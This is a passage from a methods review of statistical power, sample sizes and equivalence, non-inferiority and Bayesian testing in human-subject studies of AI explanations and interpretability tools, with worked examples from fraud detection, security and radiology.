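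The comparison arm, in which analysts saw the score alone, changed most between the two studies. On the reweighted figures, its accuracy was 10 points higher in the later study, while accuracy with explanations was 2 to 3 points higher and accuracy with the data alone was almost identical. The apparent gain from explanations in 2021 came mostly from an unusually poor result on 200 purchases in the comparison arm. A 10-point shift is somewhat larger than luck in the choice of purchases would usually produce. The escalation option or the analysts' extra practice may have contributed, but too much changed at once to separate the causes.

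The size of the uncertainty also makes the two studies look less contradictory. These are the accuracy gains over the score alone, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported percentages as if every decision were independent:

| Explanation | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +7.6 (−1.3 to 16.5) | +1.0 (−3.7 to 5.7) |
| TreeInterpreter | +5.5 (−3.4 to 14.4) | −1.3 (−6.1 to 3.5) |
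| SHAP | +8.7 (−0.2 to 17.6) | −0.3 (−5.1 to 4.5) |

For every method the two intervals overlap, so a true gain of 2 or 3 points would fit both studies.

For these three analysts, the later null result is informative about accuracy, because it rules out gains of more than about 6 points. It is much less informative about regret, for which Amarasinghe and colleagues plot 90% intervals without giving the numbers. Regret depends heavily on missed frauds, and each arm contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38–41% with explanations. For SHAP, the 95% interval on that difference runs from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of 5, so the explanations could have done real harm that the study was too small to detect.

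For fraud analysts in general, the null result rules out very little. If the benefit varied between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the intervals on accuracy would widen from about ±5 to about ±16. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a regression on decision time that controlled for which analyst made each decision, found the same slowdowns, and concluded that having only three analysts did not invalidate their findings. The regression removes differences in how fast the analysts work, but it doesn't measure how much the effect of an explanation differs between them, and a claim about other analysts depends on that. A better defence is that these three were all the analysts available for this system. A merchant deciding whether to show explanations to its current staff can reasonably treat those analysts as fixed.

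The fixed order of the arms is another problem, because the analysts always saw the data-only arm first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP, the first explanation shown, may have slowed the analysts partly because they had not yet learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

Their placebo arms are still valuable, because without them a benefit could come from the mere presence of an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also used placebos, but did not limit participants to experts, and found a different pattern. Explanations that people could act on raised participants' scores, but survey ratings did not differ significantly between real explanations, placebos and no explanation.

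Newer expert studies vary widely in size. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) tested a conversational tool for explaining energy forecasts on three experts, and acknowledges that this limits both power and generalisability. Medical studies of AI assistance are often larger, though most test whether the AI helps, not whether its explanations do. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 cases, and the researchers cited Hillis and Schartz to justify the numbers of both readers and cases. Such studies show that recruiting more than a dozen experts is feasible when a field expects it.

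### Getting more precision from scarce experts

Pairing experts, so that each one works in every condition, is usually the easiest way to increase power. In Hillis and Schartz's example, eight radiologists who each read 134 patients' scans of both types give the same power as 20 radiologists who each read only one type, with about the same number of patients. Pairing the items helps too. In both fraud studies, each arm had its own purchases, so one arm could get harder ones by chance. With three analysts and three conditions, researchers could rotate the purchases so that each one appears once in every condition, each time with a different analyst. Differences in difficulty would then cancel out. If the same expert has to see a case twice, they may remember it. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual remedy in radiology, which is to randomize the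 order and leave at least a month between readings.

When each person can work in only one condition, a baseline score recovers some of the benefit of pairing. Researchers give everyone a short audit before the experiment and include the score in the analysis. If it correlates at r with the final score, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.6, the audit study needs about 41 people per group instead of 64. Item characteristics, such as the value of a purchase, can serve the same purpose. Researchers should choose these covariates before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several and keep the one that makes the effect significant.

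More items help most when they are varied. Fifty audits of near-copies of one flawed model mainly measure how well the tool works on that flaw. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original study. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that this literature has focused on the number of items and neglected how researchers choose them. In its view, it matters more that items produce an effect for the hypothesised reason. Both points matter for audit studies, because a large set of flaws is of little use if testers can find them all through an accidental clue unrelated to the tool.

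Researchers can also include more of the rare cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases, which makes its estimates more precise but limits any conclusion that depends on how common cancer is. Similarly, Jesus and colleagues' sample of 200 purchases contained about 100 frauds, more than Amarasinghe and colleagues had in 500. Researchers can reweight the results to the real rate afterwards, as in the table above, provided people don't behave differently when frauds or tumours are more common than usual.

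Sequential designs, which let a study stop early, need stricter thresholds because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. With two equally spaced looks at the .05 threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%, and with five it reaches 14%. A Pocock design keeps the rate at 5% by using the same stricter threshold at every look, which is .029 for two looks. With two looks, an O'Brien–Fleming design uses a much stricter threshold at the first (.005) and leaves the final one almost unchanged (.048). Alpha-spending functions set thresholds when researchers can't fix the timing of the looks exactly in advance.

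In the audit example, a two-look Pocock design would test after 35 people per group and, if the result wasn't yet significant, again after 70. If the tool truly adds 10 points, nearly half of studies would stop at the first look, and the average study would use about 54 people per group instead of 63 or 64. If the tool does nothing, almost all studies would run to 70, unless the researchers also plan a rule for stopping when success has become unlikely. Early stopping also exaggerates effects, because the first look is significant in the tool's favour only if the observed benefit is at least about 10.4 points. Every study that stops there therefore overestimates a true benefit of 10.

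Sequential testing with few experts works only if more experts are added between tests. If the analysis treats judgments as independent, adding judgments from the same three people and testing again would produce false positives at any threshold. It is better to recruit experts in waves and analyse each expert's average benefit.

If no single laboratory can find enough experts, several can run the same protocol and pool their data. With a τ of 5 points and plenty of judgments, the 95% interval shrinks from ±12.4 points for one laboratory with three experts to about ±2.5 for six such laboratories, provided the average benefit is the same in each. If the average benefit varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval is about ±4.4, and adding laboratories helps more than adding experts to the existing ones. The laboratories have to agree on the task and the scoring,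 and all of them have to contribute their results, whether or not they were significant. Card and colleagues recommend that researchers share anonymised raw data from human evaluations. This would also make it possible to pool studies after the fact, since a table of averages doesn't show how much the experts differed.

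## How often are current studies too small?

Nobody knows exactly how often current studies are too small, because no review published by late 2026 appears to have calculated the power of studies on explanations directly. Reviewers have instead recorded sample sizes and counted missing power analyses, and researchers in computer security and language technology have estimated power in their own fields.

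A study may have no reported power analysis, low power for some stated effect, or false conclusions, and none of these implies the others. A team that never calculated power may have recruited 500 people, and a badly underpowered study can still reach the right conclusion.

### Missing power analyses

The best count comes from Peters and Carman's *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023). In July 2022 they searched three databases for papers in which people gave their views on AI-generated explanations. After screening 1,988 titles and abstracts and excluding studies with five or fewer participants, they had 220 papers published since 2012.

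Peters and Carman then looked for any reason the researchers gave for their sample size, including a power analysis, a rule of thumb, the size of earlier studies or a limited budget. Even by this standard, 194 of the papers (88.2%) gave no justification. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Some of these researchers may have done one and left it out, but Peters and Carman doubt it, since a power analysis makes a paper look stronger.

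The 26 papers that justified their sample size tended to have more participants. Based on the ranks Peters and Carman report, a randomly chosen paper with a justification has a larger sample than a randomly chosen paper without one about 66% of the time. The difference is modest and may only mean that careful researchers both recruit more people and explain why.

Peters and Carman also checked how far the papers generalised. They found at least one unrestricted conclusion in 150 papers (68.2%), such as a statement that people prefer a certain kind of explanation when the researchers had only shown that their participants did. Of these 150 papers, 127 gave no reason for their sample size. The 68.2% partly reflects wording, because a single present-tense sentence could be enough for a paper to be counted, even if the paper was more careful elsewhere.

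They also argue that many of the broad conclusions lacked support, because quantitative papers with such conclusions didn't have significantly larger samples than the rest (p = .061). This argument relies too heavily on a non-significant result. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from −.01 to .34, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a moderate one.

Other fields also neglect power analysis. *SoK* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) reviewed 54 papers on how software developers deal with security and collected figures from elsewhere. The table adds the figure from Peters and Carman. CHI is the main conference on human-computer interaction.

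| Papers | Share with a power analysis |
|---|---|
| Explainable AI, quantitative user studies, 2012–2022 | 12% of 126 |
| Security studies with developers, 2010–2021 | 9% of 54 |
| Usable security and privacy papers at two conferences, 2021–2022 | 7% of 146 |
| Experiments at CHI, 2018 | 1% of 519 |
| Psychology articles | 5% of 183 |
| Studies of obesity programmes in schools | 43% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* | over 60% |

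Ortloff and colleagues suggest that medicine does better partly because its journals have submission guidelines that researchers follow. Peters and Carman want AI journals to require a justification too, where feasible.

A study that reports a power analysis can still be underpowered. Beribisky, Alter and Cribbie reviewed power analyses in psychology articles in *A Multi-faceted Mess* and concluded that the procedure has several serious drawbacks. One obvious danger is that an optimistic guess at the effect size will make a small sample look adequate.

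A power analysis is only one acceptable reason for a sample size. Lakens describes six approaches, which include testing almost the entire population (as a merchant with only three fraud analysts can), aiming for a certain precision, and admitting that there is no justification.

### How many people take part?

Many interpretability methods are never tested in a human study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) contained a human study.

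The 0.7% is best treated as a lower limit, because the true share is probably much higher. Suh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for these experiments. Peters and Carman found 220 papers with user studies, far more than 128, although they searched in 2022. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five tested a method with users. They point out that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the share only to 7%, but an error at least that large is quite possible.

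Among the 128 papers with a human study, 13 gave no number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts.

Peters and Carman don't give a median or other summary of the sample sizes they collected. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same data and reports a median of 11 participants for the eight qualitative studies that involved lay users. Studies that mixed qualitative and quantitative methods had up to 1,118 participants.

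*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The mean is 95, but the standard deviation is 126, so a few large studies pull the mean up, and 81 studies had fewer than 100 participants. Healthcare studies are smaller on average, with a mean of 34.5 participants in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies in that review had 16 or fewer participants, and the researchers named sample size as a limitation in only six of those.

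Small samples can also come to look normal. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested whether people prefer language models that are better at inferring what others think. To support its choice of 50 people per group, the paper cites a 2016 count of user studies at CHI, which found a median sample of 20 and an upper quartile of 46. That comparison proves little, since a sample can be larger than most and still be too small. The paper's power analysis is a much better argument, because it found that 37 people in one group and 30 in the other would be enough for the assumed effect.

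### What these samples can detect

A study is underpowered only relative to a particular effect size, because a sample too small to detect one effect may be large enough to detect a bigger one. The table shows the power to detect three effects when comparing two separate groups at the .05 threshold, with one score per person. On the 100-point audit scale, these effects are 4, 10 and 16 points.

| People per group | Power for d = 0.2 | Power for d = 0.5 | Power for d = 0.8 | Minimum detectable effect (d) |
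|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 26% | 56% | 1.06 |
| 30 | 12% | 48% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 60 | 19% | 78% | 99% | 0.52 |
| 120 | 34% | 97% | over 99% | 0.36 |
| 250 | 61% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.25 |

Sample sizes in studies of explanations span the whole table. In the review by Rong and colleagues, experiments with separate groups usually started at about 30 people in total, which matches the top row if there are two groups. One study had 12 school students per condition, which gives a little under 50% power even for d = 0.8. Another had 1,250 people in five conditions, which matches the bottom row if the conditions were equal in size. Even then, it would have about a 39% chance of missing a true difference of d = 0.2 between two conditions.

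A study that splits fewer than 100 people into two groups has less than 70% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5. Two thirds of the studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* had fewer than 100 people, but the share that were underpowered for this effect may differ. In about 30% of the papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, each person worked in every condition, which takes fewer people. Some small studies consist of interviews and don't test a comparison. But many experiments have more than two conditions, which leaves fewer people in each group.

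### Direct estimates from neighbouring fields

Groß calculated the power of tests in security user studies from their group sizes, assuming small, medium and large true effects. Groß also calculated power at the stricter threshold that a Bonferroni correction would require for the number of related tests in each study. The tests came from a collection of 146 studies from 2006 to 2016, but most of the papers reported too little detail to use, which left 431 tests.

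| Assumed true effect | Median power | Median power with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 8% |
| Medium | 68% | 53% |
| Large | 98% | 94% |

Many of the tests had more than 80% power for a medium effect, while a similar number were well below that, a split the medians don't show. Groß suggests that researchers in the field had been assuming medium effects without saying so.

That assumption may have been too optimistic. Studies with higher power reported smaller effects, as would be expected if underpowered studies were published mainly when they overestimated the effect. Groß extrapolated this trend to 100% power and got a rough average effect of d = 0.26 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.40). Detecting an effect of that size takes about 230 people per group. If this estimate is roughly right, the typical security study had much less power than its researchers thought.

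The 0.26 is much less reliable than the power figures because it averages over studies of very different questions. The trend could also reflect sound planning, since researchers who expect a large effect can recruit fewer people. Groß thinks this unlikely because the field had few trustworthy estimates on which to base such expectations. The power figures don't depend on which explanation is right, but they may overstate power in the field as a whole, since the tests come from the papers with the most complete reporting.

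Ortloff and colleagues made a similar calculation for security studies with developers, who are scarce and expensive, much like the experts who audit AI models. Incomplete reporting limited the calculation to 140 tests in 20 studies. A later paper, *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025), states that all 20 studies were underpowered for small effects and 11 were underpowered even for large ones.

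Card and colleagues provide an older estimate for studies that use ratings, as many interpretability studies do. They collected 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a language-technology conference. In 69% of these comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. They then simulated this design with realistic variation between raters and items.

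With three raters and 100 items, a typical study had 80% power only if the true difference was about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even if ratings varied unusually little, a study needed ten or more ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.05. The systems in those studies are obsolete, but the calculation would be the same for three people rating 100 explanations if their ratings varied as much.

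Researchers could apply Groß's method to explanation studies fairly easily, because Peters and Carman have already assembled 126 quantitative papers and published their data. Researchers would still need to record the design and group sizes behind each paper's main comparison, including whether each participant worked in several conditions, and then calculate power for a range of effect sizes. Poor reporting would be the main obstacle, as it was in security.

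### From low power to false conclusions

Low power affects how many of a field's conclusions are false, though we can't tell from low power alone whether a particular conclusion is false. Suppose researchers run one study on each of 200 interpretability tools, half of which truly improve performance by d = 0.5 and half of which have no effect.

With 15 people per group, about 26 of the 100 useful tools produce a significant result, and so do about 5 of the useless ones by chance, so roughly one significant result in six is wrong. Of the 169 non-significant results, 74 come from useful tools, so anyone who read "no significant difference" as "no difference" would be wrong 44% of the time.

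With 120 people per group, 97 of the useful tools produce a significant result. About 5% of the significant results are wrong, and only 3% of the non-significant ones come from useful tools. In this example, low power makes positive findings somewhat less reliable and negative findings far less reliable.

If only 20 of the 200 tools work, nearly two thirds of the significant results in the small studies are false positives, compared with about a third in the larger studies. Adding participants lowers the share of false positives, but it stays high when most of the tools tested don't work.

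Good power also does not prevent bias. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested whether people classify items better with help from models that base their predictions on human-readable concepts. The researchers planned the study unusually well. They simulated it in advance and found that 85 people in each of four conditions would give 82% power to detect a small interaction. They then recruited that many people without looking at the outcomes along the way.

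However, they excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, including 130 in the condition without AI support and only 9 in the condition with interactive concepts. If each condition ended up with about 85 people, the exclusions removed roughly 60% of the unsupported group and 10% of the interactive one. The researchers suspect that people without AI support weren't used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden in it. Those who remained may have been more attentive than people in the other conditions. This bias would make AI support look less useful than it is, and a larger sample recruited in the same way wouldn't remove it.

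### When a small study is reasonable

Peters and Carman accept that a power analysis may be too much to require of a pilot or exploratory study, but only 11 of their 220 papers described their study as either.

*Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model tool for changing people's habits, is a good example of reporting limited power openly. The researchers called the study exploratory and did no power analysis beforehand, but they calculated the minimum effect they could detect with 54 participants: d = 0.39 for changes within each person and d = 0.78 for differences between conditions. The observed differences between conditions were all smaller than 0.25 in either direction, so the study can't show which condition was better.

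*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), which had 10 people per arm, tells readers to look at the estimates and intervals for individual tasks instead of single p-values. It also reports 47% power at the observed effect (d = 0.89), but this figure adds no information beyond the p-value.

Qualitative studies have different aims. McAreavey and colleagues installed a smart heating system in 10 homes and followed 18 people for seven weeks, simulating attacks on the system during that time. From interviews, diaries and usage logs, they found that participants paid little attention to the explanations. Eighteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but enough to show that it happens and to explore why. A larger online experiment could easily miss this. Qualitative studies still need a reason to stop recruiting, usually that further interviews no longer bring up anything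 new. None of the 27 qualitative papers that Peters and Carman reviewed gave such a reason.

Larger samples may also be a poor use of money. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (Faridani, 2024) gives a way to estimate how many more significant results a set of experiments would have produced with larger samples, without assuming anything about the true effects. It estimates that doubling every sample in randomised trials from economics journals would have raised power by only 7.2 percentage points on average. By comparison, going from 30 to 60 people per group raises power by 30 points when d = 0.5. Many of the economics trials must therefore have had high power already, or have tested effects so small that doubling the sample would hardly help. Faridani advises funders to pay for better measurement and better experiments before larger ones. It is unknown whether the same is true of explanation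 studies.

One defence of small samples is that only large effects matter. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated quality scores with human ratings on 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, to test whether the scores could replace the ratings. According to the paper, that is enough to detect correlations of 0.5 or more with 80% power. The researchers argue that a score good enough to replace human judgment would show a correlation at least that large, and that a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use.

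This argument is better than most because it starts from what would be useful rather than what is usual in the field. But it leaves out correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. If a score's true correlation with human ratings were 0.4, a study with 25 or 30 explanations would detect it only 50–60% of the time, so the researchers could easily miss a score that might be useful by their own standard.

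## How can a study show that a method makes no worthwhile difference?

A study can show that a method makes no worthwhile difference by ruling out every effect large enough to matter. It can't show that the effect is exactly zero, because in any realistic sample a true effect of a tenth of a point looks the same as zero. An ordinary significance test doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter, though researchers often write as if it did. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

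An equivalence test needs one extra ingredient, an equivalence margin, which is the range around zero within which a difference is too small to matter. Suppose the audit researchers wouldn't change any decision over a difference of less than 5 points on the 100-point scale. Their margin is then ±5 points. (Choosing it takes a judgment about costs and benefits, and they should make that judgment before they see the data.)

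### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary test starts by assuming that the tool does nothing. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the tool makes a difference that matters, and the data have to overturn that. Since the tool could matter by doing harm or by helping, there are two null hypotheses:

- The tool lowers the average score by 5 points or more.
- The tool raises the average score by 5 points or more.

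The usual procedure, known as TOST for "two one-sided tests", tests each of them separately. Each t-statistic is the distance from the observed difference to one edge of the margin, measured in standard errors:

t(lower) = (observed difference + 5) / standard error

t(upper) = (observed difference − 5) / standard error

The researchers conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the .05 threshold and with large samples, this requires a t(lower) of at least 1.65 and a t(upper) of −1.65 or below.

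Suppose people with the tool score 2 points higher on average. With 30 people per group, the standard error is 5.16 points, so t(lower) is 7/5.16 = 1.36 (p = .09) and t(upper) is −3/5.16 = −0.58 (p = .28). Neither test is significant. With 300 people per group, the standard error falls to 1.63, and the two statistics become 4.29 (p < .001) and −1.84 (p = .03). Both tests are significant, so the researchers can reject a true difference of 5 points or more in either direction.

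A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. Because it leaves out 5% on each side, one-sided tests at the .05 level reject every true difference below its lower end or above its upper end. The conditions count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With 30 people per group, the interval runs from −6.6 to 10.6 points, so it extends past the ±5 margin on both sides. With 300 per group, it runs from −0.7 to 4.7, which is inside the margin.

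Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains why running two tests doesn't call for a stricter threshold, such as a Bonferroni-corrected one. The tool can't both lower and raise scores by 5 points, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. If the tool adds 5 points or more, a false claim of equivalence requires a significant result on the upper test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Researchers who test ten tools and announce equivalence for whichever ones pass still need a correction.

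Lakens applies the test to a replication of a psychology experiment that had reported that seeing organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. In the replication, with 184 people, the two groups differed by 0.03 points on a 7-point scale. With a margin of ±0.384 points, the two tests gave p-values of .001 and .004. This result is much stronger than "no significant difference" because it rules out a difference of 0.384 points or more, though smaller differences remain possible.

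### Combining it with an ordinary test

Researchers can run an equivalence test alongside an ordinary test on the same data. There are four possible results, shown here for the audit study with a margin of ±5 points:

| People per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | −6.6 to 10.6 | −8.3 to 12.3 | No | No |
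| 300 | 2 | −0.7 to 4.7 | −1.2 to 5.2 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.2 to 3.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 6 | 3.3 to 8.7 | 2.8 to 9.2 | Yes | No |

The study with 30 people per group is undetermined because it rules out neither a zero effect nor a benefit of 10 points. The study with 1,000 people per group shows a real effect that is too small to matter, and a paper that reported only the p-value of .03 could easily mislead people into buying the tool.

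In the last row, the tool helps, but the true benefit could be anywhere from 3 points, which isn't worth having, to 9, which is. To show a *worthwhile* benefit, the whole interval would have to lie above 5 points. In *REACT to NHST*, Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a rule with three outcomes: accept practical equivalence if the whole confidence interval is inside the margin, reject it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise stay undecided. When they applied the rule to scores on a dementia questionnaire, small samples left every comparison between groups undecided. Larger samples showed that Alzheimer's patients differed from the control group by more than the margin and that people with mild impairment were practically equivalent to it, but the comparison between the two patient groups stayed undecided.

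Izbicki and colleagues use 95% intervals instead of 90% ones, as does the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials. This lowers the allowed chance of falsely concluding equivalence from 5% to 2.5%. The study with 300 people per group narrowly fails to show equivalence by that standard, because its 95% interval reaches 5.2. Either convention is defensible, but researchers should choose one in advance.

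Treating many judgments from a few experts as independent can also make conditions look equivalent when the data don't establish it. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the 90% interval for the accuracy gain from SHAP is about −4.3 to 3.7 points for the three fraud analysts tested, which is within an equivalence margin of ±5. But if the gain varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for analysts in general is about ±11 points, which is too wide to show equivalence.

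### How many people does it take?

When the true effect is zero, the number of people for each of two separate groups is approximately

n per group = 2 × [z(α) + z(β/2)]² / Δ²

where Δ is the margin in standard deviations. Here z(α) is 1.645, because each test is one-sided. β is the acceptable chance of missing a true equivalence, which is 20% for 80% power. A study can miss it by crossing either edge of the margin, so the formula allows 10% for each edge, and z(β/2) is 1.28. For the margin of ±5 points (Δ = 0.25), this comes to about 275 people per group.

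Lakens gives 429 people per group for a margin of d = 0.2, 191 for 0.3 and 70 for 0.5. That is only slightly more than it takes to *detect* effects of the same size (394 for d = 0.2 and 64 for d = 0.5). But these numbers assume a true effect of exactly zero, which is optimistic. A tool that isn't worth using may still help a little. The other columns of the table show what happens then, using the same approximation:

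| Margin | True effect zero | True effect d = 0.1 (2 points) | True effect d = 0.2 (4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 (±4 points) | 429 | about 1,240 | impossible |
| d = 0.25 (±5 points) | 275 | about 550 | about 4,950 |
| d = 0.3 (±6 points) | 191 | about 310 | about 1,240 |
| d = 0.5 (±10 points) | 70 | about 82 | about 138 |

The number of people a study needs depends on the gap between the true effect and the nearer edge of the margin. If the gap halves, the study needs roughly four times as many people. If the true effect lies exactly on the edge, no sample size will raise the chance of passing above 5%. A smaller gap also lowers power when the sample size is fixed, so the study with 300 people per group has 84% power if the tool does nothing but only 57% if it adds 2 points.

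Lakens points out a worse problem with small studies, which is that their confidence intervals may be wider than the whole margin, leaving them no power to show equivalence. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 88 people per group before any observed difference can pass an equivalence test with a ±5-point margin, and at that size only a difference of almost exactly zero passes. With 50 people in each of two groups, which is more than many studies of explanations have, the margin would have to be more than ±6.6 points for any result to pass, and nearly ±12 points for 80% power.

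Testing everyone in both conditions reduces the number of people needed for an equivalence test as much as it does for an ordinary test. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 138 people tested in both conditions can replace the 550 split between two groups.

### A test that no data could have passed

Tomihari, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks*, studied how a blurred screen slows people down when they click on targets with a mouse. They then enlarged the targets by an amount meant to cancel the effect. The strongest blur added 213 milliseconds (20.6%) to the average movement time with the original targets and 56 milliseconds (5.6%) with the enlarged ones. To show that movement times with enlarged targets were equivalent to those on a sharp screen, they ran 40 equivalence tests, one for each combination of blur, distance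 and target size, but none showed equivalence.

They suggest that this was probably because only six people took part. The problem was more serious than low power, because the tests were impossible to pass. For each comparison, Tomihari and colleagues calculated the six people's differences in movement time, took the standard deviation s of those differences, and set the margin at 0.2 × s. The standard error of the average difference is s/√6, so the best result the data could give, an average difference of exactly zero, produces

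t = 0.2s / (s/√6) = 0.2 × √6 ≈ 0.49

on each side. With six people, a one-sided test at the .05 level requires a t of at least 2.015. Any average difference other than zero brings one of the two statistics closer to its edge and makes the result worse. The s cancels out, so more consistent participants wouldn't have helped either: the margin would have shrunk along with the noise. The smallest possible p-value was about .32, even before the correction for 40 tests.

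With this margin, a study needs at least about 70 participants to be able to pass even a single uncorrected test, and about 215 for 80% power. Anyone could have calculated these numbers before the experiment. The failed tests are therefore no evidence that the enlargement didn't work, and the drop from 213 to 56 milliseconds is much more informative. Tomihari and colleagues offer the tests only as guidance for future studies, and they warn against reading their non-significant differences as evidence of no difference.

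A margin fixed in milliseconds would have avoided the impossibility. With a margin of ±50 milliseconds, for example, results from six people could have passed a single test if their differences had a standard deviation below about 60 milliseconds. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) also objects in principle to margins based on the observed standard deviation, because a valid hypothesis can't depend on the data that will test it. Lakens's 2017 guide allows such margins, but Izbicki and colleagues quote later advice from Lakens to set margins in raw units wherever possible.

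### When only one direction matters

Sometimes a study only needs to show that a new method isn't much worse than the old one. For example, a company might want to replace explanations that take an expert an hour to write with cheaper automated ones. It can use a non-inferiority test, which has a single null hypothesis that the new method is worse by the margin or more. In the audit example, this is the lower of the two one-sided tests. The company can call the new method non-inferior if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −5 points, however far the upper end extends. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 199 people per group, compared with 275 for the equivalence test.

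The mirror image of this test checks whether any benefit is below the worthwhile level. The null hypothesis is that the tool adds 5 points or more, and the test passes if the upper end of the interval is below 5. Lakens calls this a test for inferiority, which is slightly confusing because a method can pass it without being worse than what it is compared with. A tool that badly misleads auditors would pass easily, so a pass can justify not buying the tool but doesn't show that it is harmless.

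Claims about safety tools call for different tests depending on which effects would make the claim false:

| Claim | What the data must rule out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The tool isn't worth its cost | A benefit of 5 points or more | Mirror image of non-inferiority |
| Giving auditors the tool doesn't make them miss more flaws | A loss of 5 points or more compared with no tool | Non-inferiority |
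| The cheap tool can replace the expensive one | A loss of 5 points or more compared with the expensive tool | Non-inferiority |
| People understand two kinds of SAE feature equally well | A difference of the margin or more either way | Equivalence |
| The tool helps enough to be worth using | A benefit of 5 points or less | One-sided test against +5 |

The second row is probably the easiest for researchers to skip. People who trust a tool that points them to the wrong part of a model may do worse than they would alone, and finding "no significant harm" in a study of 20 people is only weak evidence that this isn't happening. The European Medicines Agency treats non-inferior safety, showing that a treatment doesn't increase a risk by an unacceptable amount, as a separate objective. An auditing study could do the same by setting a tight margin for missed flaws and a looser one for time spent.

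When a new tool replaces an old one, the two can perform equally well because neither works, so non-inferiority to an unproven tool shows little. Small losses can also add up. If each new tool is allowed to be 4 points worse than the last, performance could fall by 20 points after five replacements without any test failing. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) discusses this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, and cites work suggesting that it isn't a major concern on average. Nobody knows whether that would hold for interpretability tools, but comparing each new tool with the best one so far, or with no tool, would largely avoid the problem.

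### Bayesian alternatives

An equivalence test limits how often researchers will wrongly declare equivalence over many studies. It doesn't give the probability that a particular tool makes no worthwhile difference. Bayesian methods can give that probability if researchers first specify a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible effect is before they see the data. They then combine the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect is afterwards.

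One approach uses a region of practical equivalence, which is another name for the equivalence margin. Researchers find the 95% most credible values in the posterior. They accept that the tool makes no practical difference if all of these values lie inside the region, reject it if all lie outside, and otherwise remain undecided. Suppose the region is ±5 points, each group has 300 people, the observed difference is 2 points, and the prior treats all effects as equally plausible. The credible values then run from −1.2 to 5.2 points, so the verdict is "undecided", even though the posterior probability that the true effect lies inside the region is 97%. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) criticises the rule for giving the same verdict whether the interval is almost entirely inside the region or spread across its edge. Reporting the probability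 itself seems better.

With 30 people per group, that probability is 63% under the same prior. Someone who already doubted that the tool does much might use a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability would then be 94%, but that prior gives 90% even without the study's data. In a small study, most of the answer can come from the prior, so researchers should report how the result changes with other reasonable priors.

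A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Usually one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other spreads probability over a range of effects. Suppose again that there are 300 people per group and a difference of 2 points, and that the alternative is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The Bayes factor is then about 3, so the data are about three times as probable if the tool has no effect as they are under the alternative. The Bayes factor falls to 1.2 if the standard deviation is 3 points and rises to 8.7 if it is 30 points. A wider alternative gives more probability to large effects that didn't appear, which strengthens the apparent evidence for no effect. The alternative should therefore describe the effects people actually expect from the tool. To turn a Bayes factor into the probability that the tool has no effect, researchers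 must also say how likely they thought each hypothesis was beforehand.

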